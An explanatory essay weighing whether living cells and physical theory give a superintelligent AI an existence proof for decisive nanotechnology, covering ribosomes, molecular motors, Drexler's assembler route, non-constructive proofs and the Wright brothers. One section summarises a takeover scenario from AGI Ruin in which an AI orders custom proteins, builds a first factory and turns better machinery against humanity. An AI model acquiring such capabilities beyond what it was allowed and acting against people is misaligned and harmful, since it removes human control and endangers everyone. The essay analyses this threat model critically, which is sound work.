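# Nature and physical theory as existence proofs for a superintelligent first mover

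## Background: first inventors, followers and the machinery of cells

An inventor who sets out to copy a rival's machine knows that it works, even without drawings or any idea what is under the casing. The rival had to spend years and money without knowing whether such a machine was possible.

The same difference matters in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence. If an AI system far more capable than any human researcher tried to invent a technology powerful enough to defeat every opponent, it would be first, with no human device to imitate. Some writers hold that it could still learn what is possible from nature and physics, because living cells contain working molecular factories and established physics permits devices that nobody has yet made. Critics answer that most of the work remains after an inventor knows that something is possible. The dispute relies on six terms and a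 fair amount of cell biology.

### Terms

An *existence proof* is evidence that something is possible, either because an instance of it exists or because accepted theory implies that one could. The phrase comes from mathematics, where a proof can establish that an equation has a solution without finding it. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build a flying machine. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, uses this example and applies the same reasoning to the machinery of cells.

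A *first mover* is the first party to build a technology, with no earlier builder to learn from. For example, when the first baker to try making bread rise without yeast got a flat loaf, the baker could not tell whether the batch was bad or the idea was impossible. A *follower* builds a technology after learning that someone else has built it, like a second baker who has eaten the first baker's risen loaf. Followers differ in how much else they know. Some bakers may have only tasted the bread, while others have the recipe.

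An *engineering path* is the sequence of tools, materials, experiments and intermediate devices that leads from what is available now to a working product. For a loaf of bread, the path includes the flour, an oven that holds its temperature, and all the flat loaves baked before the good one.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and engineering. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people in chemistry, strategy and other fields. A *decisive technology* would let its first holder overpower all rivals. *If Anyone Builds It* counts advanced nanotechnology as one, arguing that an AI with a lead of only months could use it to destroy all competitors.

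### Scale, heat and chemical bonds

The natural unit for cell machinery is the nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. *The Chemical Components of a Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) gives the width of a carbon atom as about 0.2 nanometres. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists a water molecule at 0.3 nanometres and an average protein at 3 to 6. The bacterium *E. coli* is 2 to 4 thousandths of a millimetre long, or the length of several hundred proteins in a row.

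Everything at this scale is constantly moving because of heat, which is the random motion of molecules. About 10¹³ water molecules strike every protein in a cell each second, according to Asimov Press' *Fast Biology*. Biophysicists therefore compare any energy they care about with the thermal energy *kT*, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. At body temperature (37 °C, or 310 kelvin), *kT* is about 2.6 kilojoules per mole, where a mole is 6 × 10²³ molecules.

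The comparison is useful because, if one state of a molecule has an energy higher than another by an amount *E*, the odds of finding the molecule in the higher state shrink as e^(−*E*/*kT*). For a gap of 1 *kT* this factor is 0.37, so heat alone constantly carries the molecule back and forth. For 5 *kT* it is 0.007, and for 20 *kT* about 0.000000002. The Neher Lab's lecture notes (2020) therefore treat the ratio of an energy gap to *kT* as deciding whether a change happens spontaneously and whether it can reverse.

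Chemical bonds fall on both sides of this line. In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons, usually one pair. These bonds point in fixed directions, which gives a molecule its geometry, and heat almost never breaks them. According to Macmillan's *Covalent Bonds Are Much Stronger and More Stable Than Noncovalent Interactions*, breaking the carbon–carbon bond in ethane takes about 140 times the thermal energy at room temperature. Fewer than one ethane molecule in 10¹² is broken at any moment.

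An ionic bond is the attraction between a positively charged atom or group and a negatively charged one. Its energy follows Coulomb's law, *E* = *C q₁q₂* / (*D r*), where *q₁* and *q₂* are the charges, *r* is the distance between them, *C* is a constant, and *D* measures how strongly the surroundings screen the charges from each other. *D* is about 80 for water and 2 for an oily liquid such as hexane, so two ions at the same distance attract each other about 40 times as strongly in hexane as in water.

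A hydrogen bond forms when a hydrogen atom covalently bonded to oxygen or nitrogen is also attracted to another oxygen or nitrogen atom nearby. The bond is strongest when the three atoms lie in a line. Van der Waals attraction acts between any two atoms at close range. The electrons around one atom shift briefly to one side, the uneven charge induces a matching shift in the other atom, and the two atoms attract each other weakly.

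The figures for single bonds in the table below come from Macmillan's *Weak Interactions Are Important Biochemical Properties*. The general covalent range comes from LON-CAPA's *Properties and Energy Contents of Chemical Bonds*, and the last row, on the cell's fuel molecule ATP, comes from BioNumbers. The right-hand column shows each figure divided by 2.6.

| Interaction | Energy (kJ/mol) | Multiples of *kT* at 37 °C |
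|---|---|---|
| Covalent bonds in general | 210–420 | 80–160 |
| Carbon–hydrogen covalent bond | about 418 | about 160 |
| Ionic, two single charges 0.3 nm apart in hexane | 231 | about 90 |
| Ionic, the same two charges in water | 5.8 | about 2 |
| Hydrogen bond | 8–20 | 3–8 |
| Van der Waals, per pair of atoms | 2–4 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Splitting of one ATP molecule in a cell | 40–60 | 16–23 |

Textbooks give different strengths for the ionic bond in water. LON-CAPA gives 20 to 30 kJ/mol, and LibreTexts' *Biochemical bonds/weak interactions* gives about 30, roughly five times the figure in the table. Much of the spread probably depends on where the ions are. Water fully screens two ions in open solution, but a charged pair partly buried in a protein has fewer water molecules around it.

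Heat keeps breaking and remaking a single weak bond, but many together hold firmly. Ten contacts worth 2 *kT* each, if their energies simply add, make 20 *kT*, and the two-in-a-billion factor applies. Geckos hang from ceilings by van der Waals forces alone. The contacts add up only if the two surfaces fit closely enough for many atoms to touch at once, which is why shape matters so much in biochemistry.

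### How a ribosome builds a protein

Proteins do most of the mechanical and chemical work in a cell. Each begins as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of ten to twenty-five atoms that come in about twenty standard kinds. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids. The cell copies the relevant stretch into a strand of messenger RNA, and a ribosome assembles the chain from that copy.

A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nanometres across. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a ribosome contains more than 100,000 atoms. *Birth, life and death of nascent polypeptide chains* describes how the small subunit matches incoming parts to the messenger RNA and the large subunit joins the amino acids. The message consists of four kinds of chemical letter in groups of three, called codons. There are 64 possible codons, enough to specify every amino acid with some left over for "stop".

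The ribosome reads a codon by fit. Amino acids arrive on carriers called transfer RNAs, each with three letters at one end and the corresponding amino acid at the other. Watkins, Li and Wu (2025), in *Translation elongation*, divide the cycle that adds each amino acid into decoding, bond formation and translocation. First, a helper protein brings a loaded carrier to the ribosome's entry site. If the carrier's letters pair with the codon there, the helper splits a molecule of GTP (a close relative of ATP) and lets go, which locks the carrier in place. The large subunit then transfers the growing chain from the previous carrier to the new amino acid, forming one covalent bond. Finally, a second helper shifts the messenger RNA by exactly one codon, about 1.4 nanometres. The empty carrier leaves, the entry site opens, and the cycle repeats until a stop codon arrives.

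Thermal jostling drives part of this shift. Rundlet, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Structural basis of early translocation events on the ribosome*, used antibiotics to stall bacterial ribosomes partway through the shift, froze them and imaged six successive structures. They found that the two subunits rotate against each other spontaneously. The helper protein catches the ribosome in the rotated position and begins to free the carrier before using its GTP. The energy from GTP goes into later stages of the movement than biologists had proposed.

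Watkins and colleagues report that ribosomes add roughly 3 to 5 amino acids a second in mammalian cells and 10 to 20 in bacteria. A chain of 300 amino acids therefore takes a bacterium about 20 seconds and a human cell more than a minute. Isolated ribosomes under the microscope add only about 0.4 a second, probably because the test tube holds fewer carriers and helper proteins than a cell. Rundlet and colleagues put the error rate at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand per step. About 97 per cent of 300-unit chains would contain no mistakes at an error rate of one in ten thousand, and 74 per cent at one in a thousand.

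### Folding

A protein leaves the ribosome as a flexible string of amino acids and has to fold before it can do anything. Some amino acids have side chains that carry a charge, some have side chains that form hydrogen bonds, and some have oily ones. Water molecules bond to one another and squeeze the oily side chains together, so these tend to gather in the protein's interior. Hydrogen bonds, charged pairs and van der Waals contacts then determine the finer details of the shape. In most proteins the sequence alone determines the final shape, which in turn determines the function. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket that fits particular molecules and speeds up one reaction between them.

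Strong covalent bonds link the chain of a protein, while mostly weak bonds hold its fold. Boiling an egg breaks the weak bonds, so the proteins in the white unravel but their chains stay intact. If Anyone Builds It compares the folding forces to static cling and names van der Waals attraction as the main one. Alberts and colleagues give a central role to the exclusion of the protein's oily groups from water. Some proteins also have covalent links between sulphur atoms, which make hair and fingernails tough.

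Weak bonds also let a protein release the molecule it holds. LON-CAPA estimates that an enzyme needs only about 8 to 12 kJ/mol of attraction to pick out the right molecule. With much more, it would hold on to the product and work slowly.

### ATP synthase, a rotary motor

Cells carry energy in ATP, a small molecule with a tail of three phosphate groups. Splitting off the last phosphate leaves ADP and releases about 20 *kT*, enough to drive changes that heat alone would hardly ever produce. The enzyme ATP synthase puts the phosphate back. *ATP Synthase*, a review of the enzyme as a model for artificial motors, gives the mass of the *E. coli* version as about 530,000 times that of a hydrogen atom. That corresponds to roughly 75,000 atoms.

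The enzyme is two motors on one shaft, one sitting in a membrane and the other projecting from it. In animals and plants, this is the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, the compartment where cells burn food. The burning pumps protons (hydrogen atoms without their electron) across the membrane, and they can flow back only through a few routes, such as this enzyme.

In *Mechanism of proton-powered c-ring rotation in a mitochondrial ATP synthase*, Blanc and Hummer (2024) simulated the membrane motor of an alga atom by atom. Its rotor is a ring of ten identical proteins, each with a negatively charged group on its rim. A proton enters a water-filled channel that reaches halfway through the membrane and binds to one of these groups, cancelling its charge. The neutral group can slide into the oily membrane, where a charged one could not easily go, and the ring turns by 36 degrees. After nearly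 a full circle, the group reaches a second half-channel, open to the other side of the membrane, and releases the proton. A fixed positive charge between the two channels stops protons from passing directly from one to the other.

The simulations also explain the direction of rotation. Before the proton arrives, turning either way requires energy. Afterwards, the energy falls towards the next position, with small barriers that thermal motion has to overcome.

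The ring turns a lopsided shaft inside the second motor, which has three catalytic sites. At any moment one site is empty, one holds ADP and one holds ATP. Each third of a turn moves every site to its next state and releases one ATP, so a full turn yields three. The second motor can also run backwards, splitting ATP to turn the shaft. *F1FO ATP synthase molecular motor mechanisms* (Frasch, Bukhari and Yanagisawa, 2022) reviews experiments in which it does this in strokes of 120 degrees. Mammals have a ring of eight subunits, according to *Mitochondrial Complex V Dysfunction in Neurodegeneration*, so a full turn takes eight protons, or about 2.67 per ATP.

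The shaft turns about 100 times a second, which makes 300 ATP molecules. *Role of Charged Residues in the Catalytic Sites* estimates that a 70-kilogram person makes about two million kilograms of ATP over a 75-year life, or some 73 kilograms a day. Yet the body holds only about 50 grams at any time, according to *My path to citrin deficiency*, a memoir by a biochemist who spent forty years on this enzyme. The average molecule must therefore be recycled about once a minute.

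### Kinesin, a walking motor

Kinesin uses ATP to haul cargo along microtubules, stiff protein fibres that run through the cell. It has two identical heads joined to a long stalk, which holds the cargo at its far end. The heads pass each other in turn, like feet, and each step covers 8 nanometres and uses one ATP.

Between steps, one head grips the fibre while the other dangles. When ATP binds to the gripping head, that head changes shape, which frees the other to swing forward. Random thermal motion carries the free head to the next binding site, where it locks on. The rear head then splits its ATP and detaches, and the motor is ready for the next step.

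Xie (2025), in *An Overview of Contrasting Experimental Results on Dynamics of Kinesin-1 Molecular Motors*, gives kinesin-1's typical speed as about 800 nanometres, or 100 steps, a second. *If Anyone Builds It* cites "as many as 200" steps a second, about double that rate. At 800 nanometres a second, a cargo would take about two weeks to travel along a nerve fibre one metre long. A single kinesin falls off after about a thousandth of a millimetre, so long trips take many motors.

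A backward pull of 6 to 8 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) stalls kinesin, so that it steps back as often as forward. Multiplying that force by the 8-nanometre step gives the most work a step can do, about 11 to 15 *kT*. An ATP molecule supplies about 20 *kT*, so kinesin can convert more than half of that energy into work when it pulls near its limit.

Biophysicists still dispute how it does so. Three groups tagged one head and timed its movements to learn whether ATP binds while one head is attached or while both are. Two groups found that it binds while one is attached, and the third found that it binds mostly while both are. Xie attributes the conflict to the tags, which may have disturbed the way the heads interact. Biophysicists disagree more about what drives the step. In one family of models, the front head changes shape and throws the other head forward. In the model Xie favours,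 random motion supplies most of the movement, and the change of shape mainly prevents backward movement.

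## The argument from living cells to molecular factories

A cell can make any protein for which it has the instructions, and it can also make another cell. Several writers start from that fact and end with a superintelligence that holds a decisive technology. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Cells contain programmable, self-copying molecular factories. (Established biology.)
2. Such factories are therefore physically possible. (Follows from premise 1.)
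3. Biology sets a lower bound on how well molecular factories can perform, not an upper bound. (Engineering conjecture, though human technology already beats biology in some respects.)
4. Ribosomes offer a first tool for building better tools. (Established biology for tools made of protein, engineering conjecture for anything harder.)
5. The remaining work is mostly thinking. (Engineering conjecture, and partly a claim about AI.)
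6. A superintelligence could therefore do the work quickly, and before anyone else. (A claim about AI.)

K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, argued for the first four in the journal article *Molecular engineering* (1981) and in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied them to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why advanced AI could be lethal. The fullest version is in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

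### Factories that run on sunlight

Algae are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. Many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. With enough light and nutrients, a population that doubled every 12 hours would grow from one cell to about a million in ten days.

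Ribosomes make the cell a programmable factory, since they build proteins from genes that people insert as well as from the cell's own. When Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made by bacteria. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the ribosome as the only programmable assembler at the nanometre scale.

A ribosome cannot copy itself, however. Self-copying requires a membrane, a supply of ATP, enzymes to copy the DNA, and much else. In nature, only a whole cell is both programmable and able to copy itself, and a cell is far more complicated than a ribosome.

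Premise 2 answers some serious objections, though it may seem too obvious to state. Drexler uses it against the worry that heat, radiation or quantum uncertainty would wreck any machine of molecular size. The same argument would prove that bacteria cannot exist. Cells also show how to cope with heat and radiation. Some copy their DNA with fewer than one error in 10¹¹ operations because their enzymes proofread the copy, and cells repair or replace the parts that radiation damages.

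The proof covers factories that resemble cells, which means soft machines that work in water at moderate temperatures. Drexler wanted more than that.

### Drexler's route from protein to harder materials

Chipmakers work downwards, cutting small patterns into large pieces of material and handling atoms in bulk. Drexler proposed working upwards from molecules that cells already build precisely. His 1981 paper matches fifteen kinds of machine component with molecules that do a similar job. Microtubules serve as beams, collagen fibres as cables and the pockets of enzymes as clamps. Bacteria have a rotary motor that spins their tails. Even a single covalent bond can act as a bearing, because the parts on either side can turn around it. Drexler reasons that if nature has all these components, engineers can combine them into machines that no cell contains, such as a programmable arm.

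The route begins with engineers designing new proteins, writing genes for them and using bacterial ribosomes to build them. The proteins then assemble themselves into machines, because parts with matching surfaces stick together in solution. Biochemists had already separated a ribosome into its more than fifty molecules, mixed them in a test tube and got working ribosomes back.

Next, the protein machines hold small reactive molecules against a workpiece, so that bonds form only where the engineers want them. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting atoms or molecules is called *mechanosynthesis*. Ordinary chemistry offers much less control. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring in a reagent will seldom replace only one chosen atom.

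Finally, the protein machines build a second generation of machines out of compact solids, with covalent bonds running in three dimensions. These would work without water and at temperatures too high for proteins. *Engines of Creation* calls them assemblers and predicts that they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. Freitas and Merkle quote a sketch of one: a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, a device behind it that reads an instruction tape, and conveyors that bring in molecules. Production by such machines is called *molecular manufacturing*.

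In 1981, nobody could predict how a chain of amino acids would fold, which left an obvious gap in the plan. Drexler answered that engineers did not need to predict how every chain would fold, because they could pick sequences that fold predictably. Natural selection, by contrast, keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could predict its shape, and mutations accumulate until the fold is only just stable enough. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰⁰. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

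If the assumed fraction is right, that calculation is an existence proof in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't help find a suitable sequence. Nevertheless, a postscript that Drexler wrote in 1988 reports that chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch, while predicting natural folds was still an unsolved problem. Its fold was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, or about 35 *kT*, compared with 6 to 15 *kT* for typical natural proteins of similar size.

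Drexler wrote that a sceptic would have to argue at least one of three things: that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Chemists now design proteins, and cells are full of complex protein machines. The remaining dispute is over the second generation, where the 1981 paper offers the least support. It argues that organic chemists already make small, rigid and highly strained structures, and that molecular machines would add further control. Drexler acknowledges that the argument rests on close analogy, not mathematical proof.

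*If Anyone Builds It* adds the examples of bone and wood, which ribosomes help make indirectly. Ribosomes make collagen, the protein scaffold on which calcium and phosphorus form hard crystals in bone, and the enzymes that produce the ingredients of lignin, the stiff polymer in wood. So proteins can direct the making of materials tougher than themselves. But the proteins don't place atoms one by one according to a program in either case, and *Engines of Creation* concedes that no cell makes diamond fibre.

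Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think it almost certain that genes could encode a tiny arm able to handle single atoms. They argue that nature has no such arm because natural selection builds complex structures through steps that are each useful, and half an arm would be useless. If they are right about this, the arm's absence from nature doesn't count as evidence that genes couldn't encode one. But the case for the arm still rests on chemistry that nobody has carried out.

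### Biology as a lower bound

Similar reasoning about evolution supports premise 3. Its advocates take the premise to mean that machines far better than the natural ones are possible. Taken literally, it is trivial, since anything that exists shows that at least that much is possible.

Drexler applies the idea first to enzymes. Many enzymes get abilities from metal ions and other small attachments, and engineers could attach a wider range than nature uses. The abilities of natural enzymes are therefore "only a lower bound" on those of engineered ones.

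Drexler argues that better machinery could be possible even though organisms don't use it. If its absence from organisms showed that it was impossible, then by the same reasoning bone would be a better structural material than graphite composite, and nerves would be faster than wires. *Engines of Creation* also suggests why life might be stuck with proteins. The whole system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes is specialised to make them, and a cell cannot shut down production while it installs a replacement.

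These examples refute the idea that evolution always finds the best design, but they are weaker evidence about any one machine. The fact that graphite composite is stronger than bone does not show that someone could build a better ribosome, or that a better one would be easy to design. If Anyone Builds It suggests only that organisms "may be relatively easy to improve upon" for minds much smarter than ours.

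### From human engineers to a superintelligence

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky has an AI do the design work that people do in Drexler's 1981 paper. He argues that a sufficiently capable system with a reasonable channel for influencing the world, such as internet access, would not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities and stop depending on human infrastructure. In his main example, which follows Drexler's route, the system orders custom proteins from commercial suppliers. These form a crude first factory that builds better machinery, which Yudkowsky imagines the system using against humanity. He treats nanotechnology as a minimum because it would be enough, even though a superintelligence might find something better.

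Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. He has heard this question less often since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This supports premise 5, because a better method solved a problem that had seemed to require impossible amounts of computation. But the success also depended on experiments, since AlphaFold 2 learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

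The companion to the book states premise 5 as a guess. It says that advanced nanotechnology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and does not expect the experiments and testing to take very long. It also expects machine superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a year's worth of human thought would take about 53 minutes.

Experiments would not speed up by the same factor. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes.

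Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever enough researcher can shorten the slow part as well. Old data may already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests run side by side can replace one slow, reliable test. A single bacterium might carry the genes for every drug that a laboratory would otherwise make separately. When a question stays open, engineers can sometimes build a device that works whatever the answer is.

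The argument's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. This is fair evidence that people can speed up a slow step by working on it directly. But the project still took thirteen years, and part of the improvement came from better machines, which people had to build and test.

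Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that developers could not afford to train a system through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so the system would have to apply skills it had learned on other problems. A first mover in that position would need to get a great deal right in few attempts.

Drexler's later view falls somewhere in between. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he agrees that design is the bottleneck and that AI will set the pace, which is close to premise 5. But he writes that the chain of necessary developments "remains long", running from systems of engineered proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. If engineers need each generation to make the next, faster design saves time but doesn't let them skip any generation.

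### What the authors do not claim

Drexler warned twice in the 1981 paper that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort involved. In *Engines of Creation* he was bolder and expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, a period that ends in 2036. Five years later, Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a book Drexler wrote with two colleagues, called the timetable unpredictable and did not choose between ten, fifty and a hundred years.

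The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was persuaded by *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and later changed his mind, writes in the 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995) that molecular technology keeps improving, but "not along Drexlerian lines". Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have so far ended up with wetter, more chemical systems than the rigid machines he envisioned.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also state that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. Even if nanotechnology is achievable in principle, they write, that does not mean early smarter-than-human AIs could build anything near the physical limits. They do not insist that a superintelligence would choose nanotechnology first, since it might find something faster.

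They also say that the book's case does not depend on any of this. The takeover scenario in its second part deliberately leaves out general-purpose, atomically precise manufacturing, and they believe that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no single invention could guarantee victory. Showing that assemblers were impossible would therefore defeat the argument from cells to advanced molecular factories, but a critic would still have to answer the book's case.

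## What an existence proof tells an inventor and what it leaves out

Mathematicians have a precise version of the distinction between possibility and success, and they have quarrelled over it since the nineteenth century.

### Proofs with and without an example

A *constructive* proof that an object exists produces the object or gives a method for finding it, while a *non-constructive* proof does neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* illustrates the difference with the theorem that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational result. Irrational numbers, such as √2, cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers.

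The non-constructive proof starts with √2^√2. If this number is rational, it is an example of an irrational number raised to an irrational power giving a rational result. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational. One of the two examples must work, but the proof doesn't show which. The constructive proof gives specific numbers, since √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3.

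In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite set of basic expressions generates a certain infinite family of algebraic expressions, but he did not show what was in the set. The mathematician Paul Gordan called this theology. Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl said that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* (1997), the strictest critics read "there exists" as "we can construct".

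Finding something that has been proved to exist can take a very long time. Suppose a host wants a large party with no group of *s* guests who all know one another, and no group of *s* who are all strangers. Paul Erdős proved in 1947 that about 2^(*s*/2) guests are possible, and *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) credits his argument with starting a method of proof. The argument uses a coin toss to decide whether each pair of guests know each other. With 1,024 guests and *s* = 20, the average number of forbidden groups is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Since the average is below one, some arrangement must have none.

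Almost every arrangement has none, so a host who chose one by flipping coins would nearly always succeed. But *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (Ihringer and Mattheus, 2026) reports that no one had found an explicit rule for such parties by August 2026, even for sizes that grow only as 1.01^*s*. Erdős had offered $100 for a rule that achieves any exponential growth. Ihringer and Mattheus improved on one older family of rules, starting from a construction that ChatGPT 5.6 suggested.

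A related problem is how large a party can be with no six mutual acquaintances and no *t* mutual strangers. According to *Polynomial families of incident flags and explicit off-diagonal Ramsey graphs* (2026), known explicit rules produce such parties with about *t*² guests, while a non-explicit proof shows that parties of nearly *t*⁵ guests exist.

These problems need no laboratory or materials. All the work left after the existence proof is thinking, yet it has occupied mathematicians for almost eighty years. So even if premise 5 is right and the rest of the work on molecular factories is mostly thinking, that work may still take a long time.

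### Five kinds of information

An engineer who studies a cell is better off than Gordan was, because the cell is right there under the microscope. But it is an example of something slightly different from what the engineer wants to build. How much it helps depends on which of five things it reveals:

- *Possibility*: whether the result can happen at all.
- *Performance*: how fast, strong, efficient or cheap it can be.
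- *Conditions*: the temperature, size, fuel and surroundings it needs.
- *Mechanism*: how the parts produce the result.
- *Route*: the engineering path that leads to it.

The table applies these to a rival's finished device, a living cell and a star.

| | Rival's device | Living cell | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Certain, if the report is true | Certain, for soft machines in water | Certain, for nuclear fusion |
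| Performance | Often visible from outside | Measurable in the laboratory | Measurable from its light |
| Conditions | Ones that people can supply | Water, food, moderate temperatures | Great heat, and a huge mass to hold the fuel together |
| Mechanism | Hidden, unless someone leaks or captures it | Open to dissection | Inferred from theory and observation |
| Route | Starts from human tools, but may be secret | Division of an earlier cell | Collapse of a cloud of gas |

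The last row shows the largest difference. A follower may know nothing about how the rival built the device, but can be sure that it can be built with human tools, because a human did so. Nobody has built a cell from simple chemicals in a workshop. Every living cell came from another cell, and the first ones came from a process that no engineer could practically repeat. A first mover that relies on nature therefore knows less than a follower, even though it can examine a cell as closely as it likes.

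Freitas and Merkle are unconvinced by several objections to designing molecular assemblers now, including that assemblers are impossible, that nobody has demonstrated one, and that early design will not speed their development. The existence of cells is a good reply to the first objection, at least for assemblers that resemble cells, but the other two need different arguments.

### What proof of possibility is worth

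A calculation separates the value of knowing that a device is possible from the value of knowing how to make it. Let *p* be the probability that the device is possible, and *q* the probability that a research programme succeeds if it is. Without an existence proof, the programme's chance of success is *pq*. A proof raises *p* to 1, so the chance becomes *q*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.02, the proof doubles the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and the project will still almost certainly fail. The more doubtful the device was, the larger the proportional improvement. With *p* at 0.01, the proof multiplies the chance by a hundred, but the result is still 2%, because no proof of possibility can raise the chance above *q*.

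The proof becomes more valuable after a failure. A programme can fail because the device is impossible, which has probability 1 − *p*, or because the device is possible and the programme missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). These add up to 1 − *pq*. An inventor without a proof should therefore lower the probability that the device is possible to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

With the same figures, one failure takes it from 50% to 49.5%. With a proof it stays at 1. The gap widens as failures accumulate, as long as each new programme has the same independent 2% chance if the device is possible:

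| Failures so far | Probability that the device is possible, without a proof | Next programme's chance, without a proof | Next programme's chance, with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.53% | 2% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.23% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 2% |

A proof that an invention is possible mainly justifies persistence. If success would be worth 200 times the cost of a programme, another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success exceeds 0.5%. An inventor with a proof should then carry on past the 55 failures after which an inventor without one should give up.

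This conclusion depends on *q* staying fixed, though. Suppose the inventor has a proof but isn't sure that present tools are good enough, and thinks *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%. Since the proof has already shown that the device is possible, each failure is evidence that the tools are inadequate. After 100 failures, the probability that *q* is 2% drops to about 12%, and the next programme's chance of success drops to about 0.25%, which is almost as discouraging as having no proof at all.

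A first mover with only a few attempts, like the one in *AGI Ruin*, would also gain little from persistence and would need a high *q*.

A specimen that researchers can take apart may also reveal how it works. Suppose dissection reveals enough of the mechanism to raise *q*, the chance of success if the invention is possible, from 2% to 10%. A programme that began with a 1% chance of success now has a 10% chance. Proof that the invention is possible doubles the chance, and knowledge of the mechanism multiplies it by another five. Cells are unusually good specimens because biologists can freeze a ribosome halfway through a step, and researchers trained AlphaFold 2 on natural proteins. How much a specimen raises *q* depends on whether researchers can recognise the important part, which can be hard, as the history of flight shows.

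### What inventors took from birds

Anyone could watch birds fly and take a wing apart. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight is possible in ordinary air. They also set a minimum for how well a flying machine could perform, which turned out to be very low. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, aircraft now carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed.

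The mechanism was harder to see. Many early designs copied flapping, the most obvious thing birds do, but a flapping wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in the same stroke. George Cayley, an English engineer, noticed that large birds can glide for some time with their wings still. In 1799 he drew a craft with fixed wings for lift and separate paddles to push it forward.

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal took the curved cross-section of the wing from birds, measured its lift and built gliders. *The Wrights*, from the Library of Congress, credits him as the first to show that air could support a man in flight. But his gliders had no controls. He hung beneath them and threw his legs from side to side to keep them balanced, as *An Inkling of an Idea* describes, and he died after a crash in 1896.

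Lilienthal's death revived Wilbur Wright's interest in flying. In an 1899 letter to the Smithsonian Institution, which *Information, Please* reproduces, Wilbur wrote that his observations had convinced him that human flight was "possible and practicable". He used birds here as an existence proof, but he also used them to work out what to look for. If Lilienthal had died because shifting his weight was too feeble a way to balance, birds must have a better one. Wilbur looked for it in a book on animal motion by Étienne-Jules Marey but didn't find it.

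By May 1900, Wilbur Wright thought he had learned from watching buzzards how birds regain their balance. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), his first letter to an older glider builder in Chicago, explains that a buzzard tipped by a gust twists one wing tip up and the other down, and the air then turns it like a windmill until it is level again. Buzzards soar without a motor, so Wilbur concluded that a flyer needs skill more than machinery. He did not plan to copy the perfection of nature's machinery, because he thought people could more reasonably hope to match birds in knowledge.

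Orville Wright later denied that the brothers had learned anything original from birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that he compared watching birds to watching a magician, since people who already know the trick notice things they missed before. Wilbur's letter is better evidence of where the idea came from, since he wrote it years before the brothers had to defend their patent in court. But Orville's comparison is consistent with the history, because people had watched buzzards for thousands of years and Wilbur saw the twist when he was looking for a method of balance.

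Even then, the birds had not shown Wilbur how to twist the wings of a machine without weakening it. According to Callander, he found the answer while idly twisting the cardboard box from an inner tube in the brothers' bicycle shop. The method worked on a kite, but the full-sized gliders slipped sideways. Birds have no upright tail fin, so the Wrights had nothing to copy when they added fixed fins at the back. They later replaced the fins with a movable rudder linked to the wing controls, and did not separate the two controls until 1905.

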